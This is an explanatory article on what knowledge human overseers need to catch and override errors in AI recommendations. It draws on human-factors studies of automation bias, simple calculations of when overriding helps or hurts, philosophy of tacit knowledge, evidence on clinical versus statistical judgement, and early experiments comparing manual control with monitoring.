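# What expertise do people need to catch and override errors in AI recommendations?

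## What does a person overseeing AI recommendations have to do, and what could they need to know?

Human oversight of AI means having people check what an AI system recommends or does and giving them the power to reject it. Radiologists oversee software that flags suspicious scans, and caseworkers oversee software that scores applications. Power grid staff may take on a similar role. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes machine-learning tools that could give control-room staff recommendations in real time. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk. In each setting, an overseer checks the recommendations during operation because the AI will sometimes be wrong.

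It is not clear what an overseer must know to catch those errors. Perhaps only people with hands-on experience, who have done the work and seen how it turned out, can tell a bad recommendation from a good one. Or explicit knowledge may be enough, meaning the facts, rules, procedures and theory that people can state and teach to others. The answer affects whom an employer can hire as an overseer, and whether a hospital or a power company has to keep its staff practising work that a machine now does.

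### From noticing an error to acting on it

In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 participants worked in the control room of a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. In one scenario, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails. The pump keeps drawing methanol out, no nitrogen flows in to replace it, and the pressure falls. Air that gets into such a tank can form a flammable mixture, so the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand. Some participants had only on-screen procedures. Others also had an AI panel that showed the root cause, a short version of the procedure and the exact value to set on the controller.

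Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's values as the best possible ones, so their experiment provides no evidence about wrong advice. If one displayed value is too low, the operator first has to notice a problem. Deciding whether the AI is wrong is harder, because a mismatch between the operator's expectation and the AI's value shows only that at least one of them is mistaken. The AI's value may reflect a change in the plant that the operator has missed. To prevent the pressure from falling too far, an operator who concludes that the AI is wrong must also find a better value and enter it in time.

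Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe much the same sequence as a loop, in which overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then watch the effects. They say monitoring works only if the relevant cue is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. An expert can miss a pressure reading as easily as a novice if it is three menus deep.

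An operator who enters the low value because the panel displayed it makes what human-factors research calls a *commission error*, which means following a machine's wrong recommendation. An operator who never looks at the gauge because the panel stayed blank while the pressure fell makes an *omission error*, which means missing a problem because the machine did not report it. Both often result from *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. *Complacency* is the related habit of checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that automation bias is especially likely with a system that works well, since it is then rational to turn one's attention to other things. The errors a good AI still makes are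 therefore harder to catch.

All of this concerns one recommendation at a time, which Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight. They distinguish it from systemic oversight, in which somebody watches an AI's behaviour over many cases in order to recalibrate, redesign or retrain it. A radiologist who corrects one patient's report is doing real-time oversight, while a system designer who checks for drift, a change in the model's accuracy after deployment, is doing systemic oversight. Drift is hard to detect from a small number of cases. Suppose an AI's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. In 40 scans, a radiologist would expect two errors at the old rate and four at the new one, but there is about a 22% chance of two or fewer even at the new rate. A radiologist who misses some errors would be even less likely to notice the change. A tally of 4,000 scans would show the increase clearly, and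 the person reading it would not need to know how to interpret a scan, provided that somebody else had established the right answers.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Hands-on experience means having done the task oneself, with feedback on the results, rather than having watched or studied it. An operator who has restored a tank's falling pressure many times may sense that a value is too low before working out why. Such knowledge is often tacit, meaning that people can use it skillfully but cannot fully explain it.

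Explicit domain knowledge is what people can learn from a manual or a course. For the methanol tank, it includes the physics (pumping liquid out of a closed vessel lowers the pressure), the hazard from air, and the written procedure for a failed controller.

System knowledge means knowing what a particular AI is built on, how often it errs, and in which cases. The formaldehyde plant's AI, for example, combines two models. One, built from expert knowledge and the plant's physical equations, gives a range for the controller setting. The other, a neural network trained by trial and error, gives an exact value. In the design that Abbas and colleagues propose, the panel displays the exact value only when it falls inside the range; otherwise it displays the range alone. An operator who knows this can read a missing value as a sign that the two models disagree. Operators would need to be told this,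 if only in one sentence of a briefing, because even twenty years of running the plant before the AI arrived would not teach it.

People usually have a mix of the three kinds of knowledge. Most experienced operators also know the theory, and people can learn an AI's weak spots either from a data sheet or from working with it. So when veterans catch more errors than newcomers, the cause could be their practice, their schooling or their familiarity with the system. Researchers can learn much about one of these only if their study holds the other two constant.

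### Domain experts and people trained to spot AI failures

Writers on oversight tend to classify the people who do it rather than the knowledge it requires. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes domain experts, such as doctors and judges, who can evaluate single outputs, from people without expertise in the task whom an organisation has trained to detect AI failures. A hospital could use both, with one person monitoring the system's technical functions in aggregate while medical staff judge individual outputs. Under this division of labour the two roles involve different tasks, so it would be a mistake to ask which is better in general.

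Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, make the same distinction between "domain experts" and "oversight experts", and their workshops suggest that expertise in a task doesn't by itself give people a method for overseeing it. They gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check the points a language model had awarded to 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. The participants often fell back on checking every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They also wanted, among other things, more insight into the AI's capabilities and how it reached its decisions, which is system knowledge. The workshops involved four small groups and explored how experts approach the job, so they don't show whether people with failure training would have caught more errors.

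Neither label guarantees that a person will be a useful overseer. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the decision situation, including what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions exist and what each would do. *Causal power* means being able to make a real difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks it if the stop button is broken or if everyone else ignores the override by default. The overseer also needs self-control, which fatigue or boredom can take away, and fitting intentions, roughly the wish to do the job properly.

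Causal power limits what any knowledge can achieve. If the option to override lasts a fraction of a second, it hardly matters how well the overseer understands the plant. When the overseer does have enough causal power, the dispute is about epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues say that domain expertise usually helps with epistemic access and that training overseers might help with all four conditions, but they base this on reasoning and did not measure the effects. They deliberately keep the word "sufficient" vague because different settings demand different amounts of knowledge. Their definition therefore requires an overseer to know enough, but leaves open whether a course can teach that knowledge or only practice can provide it.

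### When overriding helps and when it does harm

For the EU's data-protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), oversight is effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A simple calculation shows how demanding that is. Let *e* be the AI's error rate. Let *h*, the hit rate, be the share of its errors that the overseer catches and corrects, and let *f*, the wrong-override rate, be the share of its correct recommendations that the overseer rejects by mistake. Compared with letting the AI act alone, the gain in accuracy is

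*e·h − (1 − e)·f*

An AI that errs 5% of the time (*e*) makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations. Suppose an overseer corrects 60% of the errors (*h*) and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct recommendations (*f*). The overseer fixes 30 errors but introduces 47.5 new ones among the 950 correct recommendations, so the total rises from 50 to 67.5. To break even, this overseer would have to lower *f* to *e·h*/(1 − *e*), which is about 3.2%. If the AI improves until it errs only 1% of the time and *h* stays the same, the break-even rate drops to about 0.6%, or one wrong override in about 165 correct recommendations.

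The calculation assumes that all errors, including every wrong override, are equally harmful. In practice, some wrong overrides are harmless, as when an operator replaces a good setting with another that works equally well. Other errors rarely do equal harm. For example, a missed tumour usually matters more than an unnecessary second scan. The table below keeps *h* at 60% and *f* at 5%, and compares equal harm with a case in which an uncaught AI error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override.

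| AI error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 | Errors created per 1,000 | Net gain, equal costs | Break-even *f*, equal costs | Net gain, missed errors cost 10× | Break-even *f*, missed errors cost 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 47.5 | −17.5 | 3.2% | +252.5 | 31.6% |
| 1% | 6 | 49.5 | −43.5 | 0.6% | +10.5 | 6.1% |

Net gains are in units of the harm done by one wrong override. At a 5% error rate, this overseer starts to do more good than harm once a missed error is about 1.6 times as harmful as a wrong override. At a 1% error rate, a missed error has to be more than 8 times as harmful. Where a wrong override is more harmful than a missed error, for instance because it shuts down a production line, the overseer has to override less often than the figures for equal harm suggest. The calculations leave out the overseer's time.

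A hit rate alone is therefore not very informative. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models rather than people acted as overseers, explains its measures using the example of a 99% hit rate and a 58% false-alarm rate. With 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, an overseer with those rates would reject nearly all the errors but also 551 of the 950 correct recommendations. The study also checks whether a rejection identifies the actual fault, since a generally suspicious overseer can reject errors by accident. Studies also differ in how they define a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts a hit when a person *accepts correct* advice, and includes only cases where the person's initial decision differed from the AI's.

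Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out signals from noise, separates two influences on the hit rate, discrimination and the response criterion. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to the detection of AI errors. In this model, every recommendation arouses some degree of suspicion in the overseer. Wrong recommendations arouse more on average, but some right ones arouse more than some wrong ones. *Discrimination*, or sensitivity, is the distance between the two averages and measures how well the overseer can tell wrong advice from right. The *response criterion* is the level of suspicion at which the overseer overrides. If suspicion follows bell curves of equal spread for right and wrong recommendations, discrimination is *d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*) and the criterion is *c* = −½[*z*(*h*)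 + *z*(*f*)], where *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For the overseer with *h* = 60% and *f* = 5%, treating every error caught as an error corrected, *d′* is about 1.9 and *c* is about 0.7, a positive value that indicates reluctance to override.

An overseer can shift the criterion for overriding without getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. If the same person becomes more cautious and wrongly overrides only 1% of correct advice, the hit rate falls to about 33%. With a 5% error rate, that means correcting about 17 errors and creating 9.5 per 1,000 recommendations, which turns the earlier loss into a small gain if missed errors and wrong overrides are equally harmful. Working conditions can also shift the criterion. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may hold back even when they should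 act. If the AI errs only 1% of the time, even the best criterion at this level of discrimination yields a gain of about a third of one error per 1,000 recommendations, and only better discrimination can increase it.

Discrimination and the criterion plausibly draw on different knowledge. To set the criterion, an overseer needs to know how often the AI errs and how serious each kind of mistake is, and a briefing can convey both. Discrimination depends on recognising when a particular recommendation is wrong. The argument for hands-on experience is strongest here, though theory, or knowing the kinds of case in which the AI fails, might improve discrimination too.

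*Human oversight of AI*, an essay in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes a hypothetical AI that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, overseen by doctors who get 80% right, and raises the question of how often the doctors could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose each diagnosis is yes or no and the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's. They will disagree about 26% of patients. The doctor will be right in 8% of all cases and the AI in 18%, so a doctor who disagrees with this AI is right only about 31% of the time. Overriding the AI at every disagreement would lower accuracy from 90% to 80%. The doctor can improve on the AI's accuracy only by recognising which disagreements justify an override, and that requires knowing the limits of both their own judgement and the AI's.

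### Two standards of success

Whether oversight has worked depends on what it is compared with. After an experiment with heart sounds, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) propose two standards in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*: the human and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the human alone. The formula above tests only the first standard.

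An overseer and an AI working together can outperform the human alone but not the AI alone, or the reverse. The overseer who turned 50 errors into 67.5 leaves the pair with an accuracy of 93.25%. If that person would have managed 90% unaided, the pair beats the human but falls short of the AI's 95%. If the AI instead malfunctions and errs 40% of the time, and the overseer corrects half of its errors but wrongly overrides 5% of its good advice, the pair reaches 77%. That is better than the AI's 60%, but a doctor who gets 80% right unaided would do better with the AI switched off. Gaube and colleagues call the most demanding form of effective oversight synergy, which at its limit means that the pair outperforms both the human and the AI.

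The skills overseers need depend on which standard their organisation adopts. To improve on a strong AI, they have to find its rare errors without overriding much good advice. To stay above their own unaided level when the AI degrades, they have to keep forming their own judgements and trust them when the AI disagrees.

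## Why might overseers need hands-on experience, and why might explicit knowledge be enough?

People who think overseers need hands-on experience usually hold that recognising a wrong recommendation takes the same ability as producing a right one. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued for something close to this in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He pointed out that a spectator who cannot play chess sees each move as clearly as one who can, but cannot tell the clever moves from the stupid ones. He thought a competent critic of prose or embroidery must at least know how to write or sew. Someone who knows how to tie a clove hitch uses that same knowledge to notice when a pupil ties it wrongly and to work out what the pupil did. On this view, a person who cannot read mammograms is in a poor position to check software that reads them.

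Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that knowing truths about a task is not enough to make someone skilled at it, which suggests that a course could not replace practice. He imagined a good chess player who tells a poor one every rule, tactic and trick he can think of. The poor player memorises them and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, or may not see how it applies to the position. A further maxim about when to use the first one would not help, because he would have to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that people acquire methods through exercises that somebody corrects.

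If a briefing warns overseers that a mammogram tool tends to mistake scars for tumours, they still have to recognise when a mark on a scan looks like a scar to use the warning.

Years of service do not automatically give people the ability either. Ryle distinguished drill, which produces habits people can carry out without thinking, from training, which develops a pupil's judgement. A recruit learns to shoulder a rifle by drill but has to think to read a map. An operator who has run the same start-up sequence a thousand times may have acquired only a habit, which is little help when a machine recommends something unusual.

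Some later philosophers reject Ryle's account and hold that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts. In a 2003 address to the Aristotelian Society, Snowdon attacked the orthodox view that the two are separate. This dispute has limited relevance to training, because even if a radiologist's skill consists of facts, they may be facts such as "a tumour looks like *this*", which a learner can grasp only by looking at scans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle used "knowledge-that" to mean considering recipes or other instructions to guide one's actions. An overseer gets roughly this kind of knowledge from a manual, so Ryle's argument bears on oversight whichever side is right.

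### Knowledge that experts cannot state

Tacit knowledge is hard to put in a manual. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that he could say he knew how to ride a bicycle, but not how he kept his balance. He explained that people rely on many details while attending to what those details add up to. He thought that focusing entirely on one detail destroys its meaning. Similarly, a radiologist may see that a scan looks wrong without being able to say which shadow makes it look wrong. If her hospital lets her override an AI recommendation only when she names the feature that justifies the override, she may have to let a wrong recommendation stand.

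The psychologist Gary Klein studied this sort of knowledge among the commanders of firefighting crews. He later described the work in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), written with Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition. The paper reports that commanders under time pressure usually came up with only one option, though Klein's team had expected them to compare two. Klein calls this process *recognition-primed decision making*. A commander recognises the fire as a familiar kind, drawing on patterns from more than ten years of real and imagined fires, and a plausible action comes to mind. He then imagines carrying it out to see whether it would work. If it would, he gives the order. If it has a flaw, he changes it, and he turns to the next most plausible action only if he cannot easily fix the first.

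An overseer can imagine carrying out an AI recommendation, just as they would an action they had thought of themselves. An operator who knows how the methanol tank behaves can imagine what should happen after setting the nitrogen flow that the AI proposes. If the pressure unexpectedly keeps falling, the operator has reason to suspect a stuck valve, a leak or a bad recommendation. A newcomer who does not know how the pressure normally behaves has no reason to be surprised. Kahneman and Klein count the ability to notice such anomalies as a mark of genuine expertise. Some physicians, for instance, sense that a case fits no familiar category and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis.

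However, experts can sometimes learn to explain what they could not explain before. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who detected life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how. Researchers questioned them closely about particular infants and drew out a set of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so experience with adult patients could have misled a nurse. After confirming the cues with nurses at a second hospital, the researchers turned them into a course for new nurses.

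This example supports both sides. Nobody could have written the course without the experienced nurses, but once it existed, a new nurse could learn the cues without discovering them herself. Kahneman and Klein say that the course spread widely, but they do not report how well the nurses who took it detected infections compared with the experienced nurses. Ryle would expect some of them to know the cues and still miss an infected infant.

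### Five AI tools in a radiology department

A similar gap between stated knowledge and skill appeared when a large US hospital tried out AI tools. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), followed 23 managers in its radiology department for 11 months in 2019. Most of the managers also read scans every day or every week. They were considering five machine-learning tools whose developers reported high accuracy, mostly as an AUC. This score is 1.0 if a tool ranks every case with the condition above every case without it, and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. A tool that judged the age of children's bones from hand X-rays scored 0.989 at telling normal from abnormal. A mammogram tool scored 0.93, which was 0.11 higher than radiologists scored.

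The managers then ran their own pilot studies, and all five tools disappointed them. The brain tumour tool, for example, marked part of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. The managers found that the tools and the studies behind them left out much of what radiologists do. In the mammogram study, the radiologists whose readings the developers used had not looked at patients' earlier scans, because the developers wanted people and AI to work from the same images. Radiologists regard skipping those scans in ordinary practice as malpractice. A breast ultrasound tool based its output on two cropped images and ignored clinical details that the managers considered very important. Lebovitz and colleagues call the recorded diagnoses *know-what* and the practices by which radiologists reach them *know-how*. They argue that a tool trained and tested on know-what alone can score well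 but still disappoint in practice.

Their evidence for this explanation is mixed. The developers of both breast tools had taken the right answers wholly or partly from biopsies or other pathology results, so reliance on expert opinion cannot be the full explanation. The pilots had a similar weakness, because in most cases the managers compared the tools with the opinions of one or two senior radiologists. Hospitals use different atlases to judge bone age, so a tool can fail a pilot just because its developers used another atlas. The department also went ahead with three of the five tools. One sorted chest X-rays by urgency, and the managers could accept its false alarms because radiologists would still read every image.

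The managers noticed that the mammogram study had left out earlier scans because they knew that radiologists always look at them. Someone who knew only the AUC would have had no reason to ask about earlier scans. But the discovery fits in one sentence ("this tool does not use earlier scans"), which an overseer who has never read a mammogram can understand. An organisation may therefore need practitioners to find what an AI tool lacks, but it may not need every overseer to be a practitioner.

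The tools date from 2019, and developers can add missing inputs, but the general complaint still appears in recent work. Yuan (2026), in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, argues that generative AI is still strongest with explicit knowledge, while human experts also pick up weak signals of trouble before any formal indicator shows it. The paper proposes future systems and does not test whether experts notice AI errors that other people miss.

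### Judging a practice without doing it

Ryle's argument supports asking overseers for some competence in the work, but it doesn't justify requiring twenty years of experience. He wrote that appreciating a performance takes less skill than giving one, and that a good drama critic may be a poor actor. If judging took full mastery, no pupil could learn from a teacher.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do a specialised job, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk about the job as its practitioners do and follow their reasoning without being able to do it. A hospital manager who has sat in on case conferences for ten years might question a diagnosis sensibly without ever having made one. If such people can judge the work well, overseers don't strictly need hands-on experience.

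That falls well short of showing that a manual is enough, because people acquire this fluency through long contact with practitioners, which a two-week course would not provide. Even conversation with practitioners can miss some of what they know. The neonatal nurses could not at first explain some of their knowledge to researchers, so they presumably could not have explained it to a colleague who only talked with them.

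### Checking an answer is often easier than finding one

An overseer has an advantage over the person doing the task, because the AI has already proposed an answer. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a word puzzle that asks what *dive*, *light* and *rocket* have in common. Few people find the answer quickly, but everyone can see that "sky" is right. Likewise, chess grandmasters could follow Garry Kasparov's ideas when led through the moves, though they could not have found those ideas themselves.

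Explicit knowledge is enough to check a recommendation when someone can state the conditions a correct answer must meet. A caseworker who knows the income limit for a benefit can see that an AI has applied the wrong one, even without having processed a claim. Someone who knows the physics of the methanol tank can rule out some recommendations in the same way. With a mammogram, however, a biopsy may be needed to settle the question, and the radiologist has to decide whether to order one. Before the biopsy, the radiologist can only check the AI's answer by reading the scan again, which takes skill at reading scans.

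People do not always use an easy check. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half of the students at the most selective US universities get it wrong, as do about 90% at somewhat less selective ones. These students all know how to add, so more expertise would not help an overseer who fails in this way, but a procedure that makes them do the sum might.

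Seeing a proposed answer can also distort how a person checks it. In an example from Kahneman and Klein, one group considers whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, another group considers the same question with $30,000, and both then estimate the price. Their estimates can differ by about $35,000, half the difference between the starting figures, because the high figure makes people think of Mercedes and the low one makes them think of Volkswagens. An overseer who sees the AI's number first may likewise recall mainly the evidence that fits it. Checking looks easy in the puzzle where "sky" is given in advance, but that example leaves out this risk because the answer offered was correct.

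### Statistical rules and the broken leg

The strongest evidence against relying on experience comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 he reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts by simple statistical formulas. As Kahneman and Klein recount, the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies and found the same tendency. Formulas or other mechanical methods did better in 63 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference.

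Part of the reason is that people are inconsistent. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a model gives the same weight to the same test score every time. Meehl also blamed clinicians for neglecting base rates, or how common each outcome is to begin with. A base rate is explicit knowledge, so a briefing can state it in one line.

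None of these studies asked people to oversee a formula, but they suggest that many experienced professionals would be like the doctor in the earlier example, who was right in only 31% of disagreements with a more accurate AI. Such professionals would do better if they rarely overrode the AI.

Meehl allowed an exception when a person knows a decisive fact that the formula does not take into account. For example, a man's habits may support a formula's prediction that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Psychologists now call this a *broken-leg case*.

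Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how decisive the fact has to be. Suppose that every decision is a yes or a no, that missed errors and wrong overrides do equal harm, and that *e* is the AI's error rate. An override is worthwhile only if, given the fact, the AI is more likely to be wrong than right:

*P*(fact | AI wrong) / *P*(fact | AI right) > (1 − *e*)/*e*

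If the AI errs 5% of the time, a fact makes an error more likely than not only if it is more than 19 times as common among the cases the AI gets wrong as among those it gets right. At an error rate of 1%, it has to be more than 99 times as common. A broken leg easily meets this threshold, but a feeling that a patient is unusual probably doesn't. The clinicians in Meehl's review often knew things that the formulas left out but still did worse overall. Either real exceptions like the broken leg were rare, or the clinicians lost more through inconsistency and false exceptions than they gained from the real ones.

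Explicit knowledge and experience both help with broken-leg cases, where the AI lacks a fact that should change its recommendation. A list of the AI's inputs can show the overseer that the fact is missing, but the overseer must also recognize that it matters. Everybody knows that someone with a broken leg will probably not go out for the evening, but it may take a neonatal nurse to know that a subtle change in an infant matters more than a reassuring score.

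### When experience produces reliable judgement

Kahneman and Klein agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted only when two conditions hold. The first is a regular environment, in which people can observe cues that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The second is an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through prolonged practice with quick and unambiguous feedback. There are usually signs before a burning building collapses, and a fire commander soon finds out whether he read them correctly. Long-term political forecasts fail the first condition, and in a study by Philip Tetlock, experienced experts made them no better than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a wider consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under specifiable conditions.

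An expert's confidence is no substitute for these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he could tell who would do well. Results from the officer school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. An overseer who says "I can't explain it, but this is wrong" may have a neonatal nurse's skill or only the young Kahneman's confidence, and cannot tell which by introspection. An employer can find out more by asking whether the work has regular cues and whether the overseer has had feedback on them.

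By this standard, the case for hands-on experience is strong for firefighting and much weaker for some of the work that Lebovitz and colleagues observed. The radiologists had no external way to confirm a bone age, and one manager said it takes at least a year to learn whether a negative breast scan was wrong. Without reliable right answers, an AI's accuracy score is doubtful, as Lebovitz and colleagues argue, but radiologists also lack the feedback they would need to turn practice into skill. Their know-how may be the best available and still contain errors that nobody has noticed.

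The case for statistical rules should also be limited to certain kinds of task. Kahneman and Klein point out that the tasks in Grove's review were generally noisy or highly complex, and that people with enough practice and rapid feedback will find simple, valid cues where these exist. They think algorithms clearly beat people either when the cues are so weak that people struggle to detect them and use them consistently, or when the task is so predictable that people lose mainly through lapses of attention. Even in these settings, they want people to supervise the algorithm, partly because conditions can change until its data no longer apply.

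Someone can be good at a job without being good at every part of it. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and consider it the rule rather than the exception. Auditors, for example, may be skilled with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Detecting an AI's errors could also be a separate skill. A radiologist gets years of practice at finding tumours, but learns to recognise the software's mistakes only if somebody reports which of its recommendations were wrong.

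Overseers often get poor feedback of this kind. With an AI that errs 1% of the time, the overseer in the earlier table overrides about 56 of 1,000 recommendations and is right only 6 times. An overseer who never learns the outcomes can believe that every override was right. Sometimes the override itself hides the outcome. A loan officer who rejects an application that the AI would have approved never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein recall an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. His predictions seemed correct because he was infecting patients himself, by examining their tongues without washing his hands in between.

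### What each side predicts

If the case for hands-on experience is right, people who have done a job with good feedback should be better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones than people who had the same briefing but no practice. Their advantage should be greatest when an error breaks a pattern that nobody has written down and when there is little time to work through a procedure. In jobs without regular cues or feedback, extra years should add confidence but little accuracy. Veterans in those jobs may override more often than newcomers without being right more often. Researchers can check this in records of real overrides.

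If explicit knowledge is enough, newcomers should catch as many errors as veterans when the check can be put into words and the newcomers carry it out. Telling overseers how often the AI errs should lead them to override fewer correct recommendations, but they would also override fewer wrong ones unless they were told which cases to suspect.

The two sides differ most clearly over which errors people will miss. If a tool makes most of its mistakes on images from one brand of scanner, and its wrong readings look ordinary, a veteran radiologist may not notice them, while a newcomer who knows about the scanner can send those images for a second reading. If the tool instead fails in a way that nobody has recorded, such as marking the scalp as part of a tumour, a list of known weaknesses would not help, but anyone who has learned to read brain scans would see the mistake at once. Experiments that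 compare practice with instruction therefore need to include both kinds of error, because a test with only one kind would favour the group with the matching knowledge.

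## Does doing a task by hand teach people to notice faults better than watching it or being taught about it?

Experimenters can separate the effect of practice from that of schooling by giving only some people practice, then giving everyone the same monitoring job. Psychologists ran such experiments in the 1970s, when autopilots were taking over work that pilots had done by hand.

### Steering a cursor and watching an autopilot

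In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens (1978) showed 18 male university students a target moving along a partly predictable path on a small screen. In manual mode, the student used a joystick to keep a cursor on the target. In automatic mode, a simulated autopilot moved the cursor and the student only watched. In both modes, a random disturbance also pushed the cursor, as gusts push an aircraft, so an odd movement did not necessarily mean that something was wrong.

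The fault was a sudden change in how the cursor responded to control. The position of the stick normally set a mixture of the cursor's speed and acceleration, but after the fault it set almost only acceleration, so anyone steering had to make corrections well in advance to keep the cursor steady. The computer introduced a fault only when the cursor was near the target, because otherwise the cursor sometimes jumped and revealed the fault. A student who noticed the change pulled a trigger, which restored normal control. If six seconds passed without a response, the computer restored normal control gradually.

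The experiment ran for six consecutive days, split into two three-day sessions. In each session the students trained for one day and took tests on the other two. One group of six steered in the first session and monitored in the second, another did the reverse, and the last group monitored in both. Each test day had 15 trials of 150 seconds, with four to six faults per trial. In ten of those trials the students also had to use their left hand to keep a second, unstable cursor centred.

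Kessel and Wickens measured accuracy by the area under a curve of hits against false alarms, the same kind of score (AUC) that developers reported for the radiology tools. They combined it with speed in a single score:

*score* = 10*A* − *t*

Here *A* is the area and *t* is the response time in seconds. A student who guesses (*A* = 0.5) and takes five seconds scores 0, and one who detects every fault instantly with no false alarms scores 10. An extra second lowers the score as much as a drop of 0.1 in *A*. Kessel and Wickens concede that the units are somewhat arbitrary, but the main comparison does not depend on them, because the students who steered were both faster and more accurate than those who watched.

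That result concerns people who are steering at the time, which overseers usually are not, so the second session is more relevant to them. After three days of steering, the first group monitored reliably better than students who were monitoring for the first time. Familiarity with the laboratory probably does not explain this, because the group that monitored in both sessions did no better in the second than in the first. Monitoring helped later steering much less. Students who had monitored first did much better than beginners on their first test day with the joystick, but the advantage was gone by the second day.

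These findings come from groups of only six people. The statistical test that supports the benefit of steering compares former steerers with first-time monitors, not with the group that had monitored for just as long. The former steerers did better than the beginners and the long-term monitors did not, but with groups this small, that does not prove that steering prepares people better than an equal amount of watching. The test also covers only the trials without the second cursor, when the students had attention to spare.

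### What people learn by steering

Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, had already explained why people might notice more while steering. A person who steers knows how she just tried to move the cursor and can compare that with how it moved. Someone who only watches has to guess whether a movement came from the autopilot or from the disturbance. Steering should therefore give people a more precise expectation of how the system normally behaves, which psychologists call an *internal model*.

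Someone steering by hand also gets information from her own movements. When the cursor begins to respond differently, she adjusts and can feel that her movements have changed. If she adjusts fully, the cursor follows the target as well as before, so the feeling in her hand may be the best sign of the fault. She can also test a suspicion by moving the stick and watching how the cursor responds. If the software allows it, a caseworker might do something similar by changing one entry in an application and checking whether the AI's score changes as it should.

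Kessel and Wickens attributed much of the advantage to these sensations in the hand. In a later experiment, they expected people to detect fewer faults with a joystick that had no resistance than with one that had 520 grams. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the US research organisation MITRE, reports that the resistance made no difference. This weakens their explanation but does not rule it out, because people can still sense where their hand is without resistance.

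The sensations cannot directly explain the better monitoring in the second session, because the people who had steered earlier no longer had anything to feel. They must have learned something about how a faulty cursor looks. Kessel and Wickens concluded in the journal version of this work, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (1982), that monitors with manual experience rely on different perceptual cues from monitors without it. If so, a person who has only watched may be looking at the wrong thing, and more watching may not correct this.

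Watching may even teach people habits that make them worse at noticing faults while steering. In the 1977 study, the same five people both steered and monitored, and the advantage of steering was only about a fifth as large as in the later experiment. They monitored about as well as the later students but detected faults less well than those students while steering. Kessel and Wickens suspect that people who had also learned to monitor kept relying on their eyes and neglected what they could feel with their hands. Both studies had so few people that the difference could also be due to who took part.

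### Pilots who noticed more with their hands free

Ephrath and Curry (1977) found the opposite in a flight simulator. Fifteen professional pilots made landings with no visibility, and, as Gawron describes the experiment, an autopilot controlled the aircraft's sideways movement, its vertical path, both or neither. The pilots took longer to notice a fault when they were controlling the affected axis by hand, and they missed faults only on axes they were controlling themselves.

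An earlier experiment by Young had a result more like Kessel and Wickens's, with monitors taking two to five times as long as controllers to detect a change. Wickens and Kessel point to several differences between Young's experiment and an early version of Ephrath's landing study. Young's participants controlled movement along only one axis, whereas Ephrath's had to handle two axes and an additional task. Young's monitors also watched a display controlled by another person, who adapted to the fault. This would have made the fault harder to see, while Ephrath's autopilot did not adapt.

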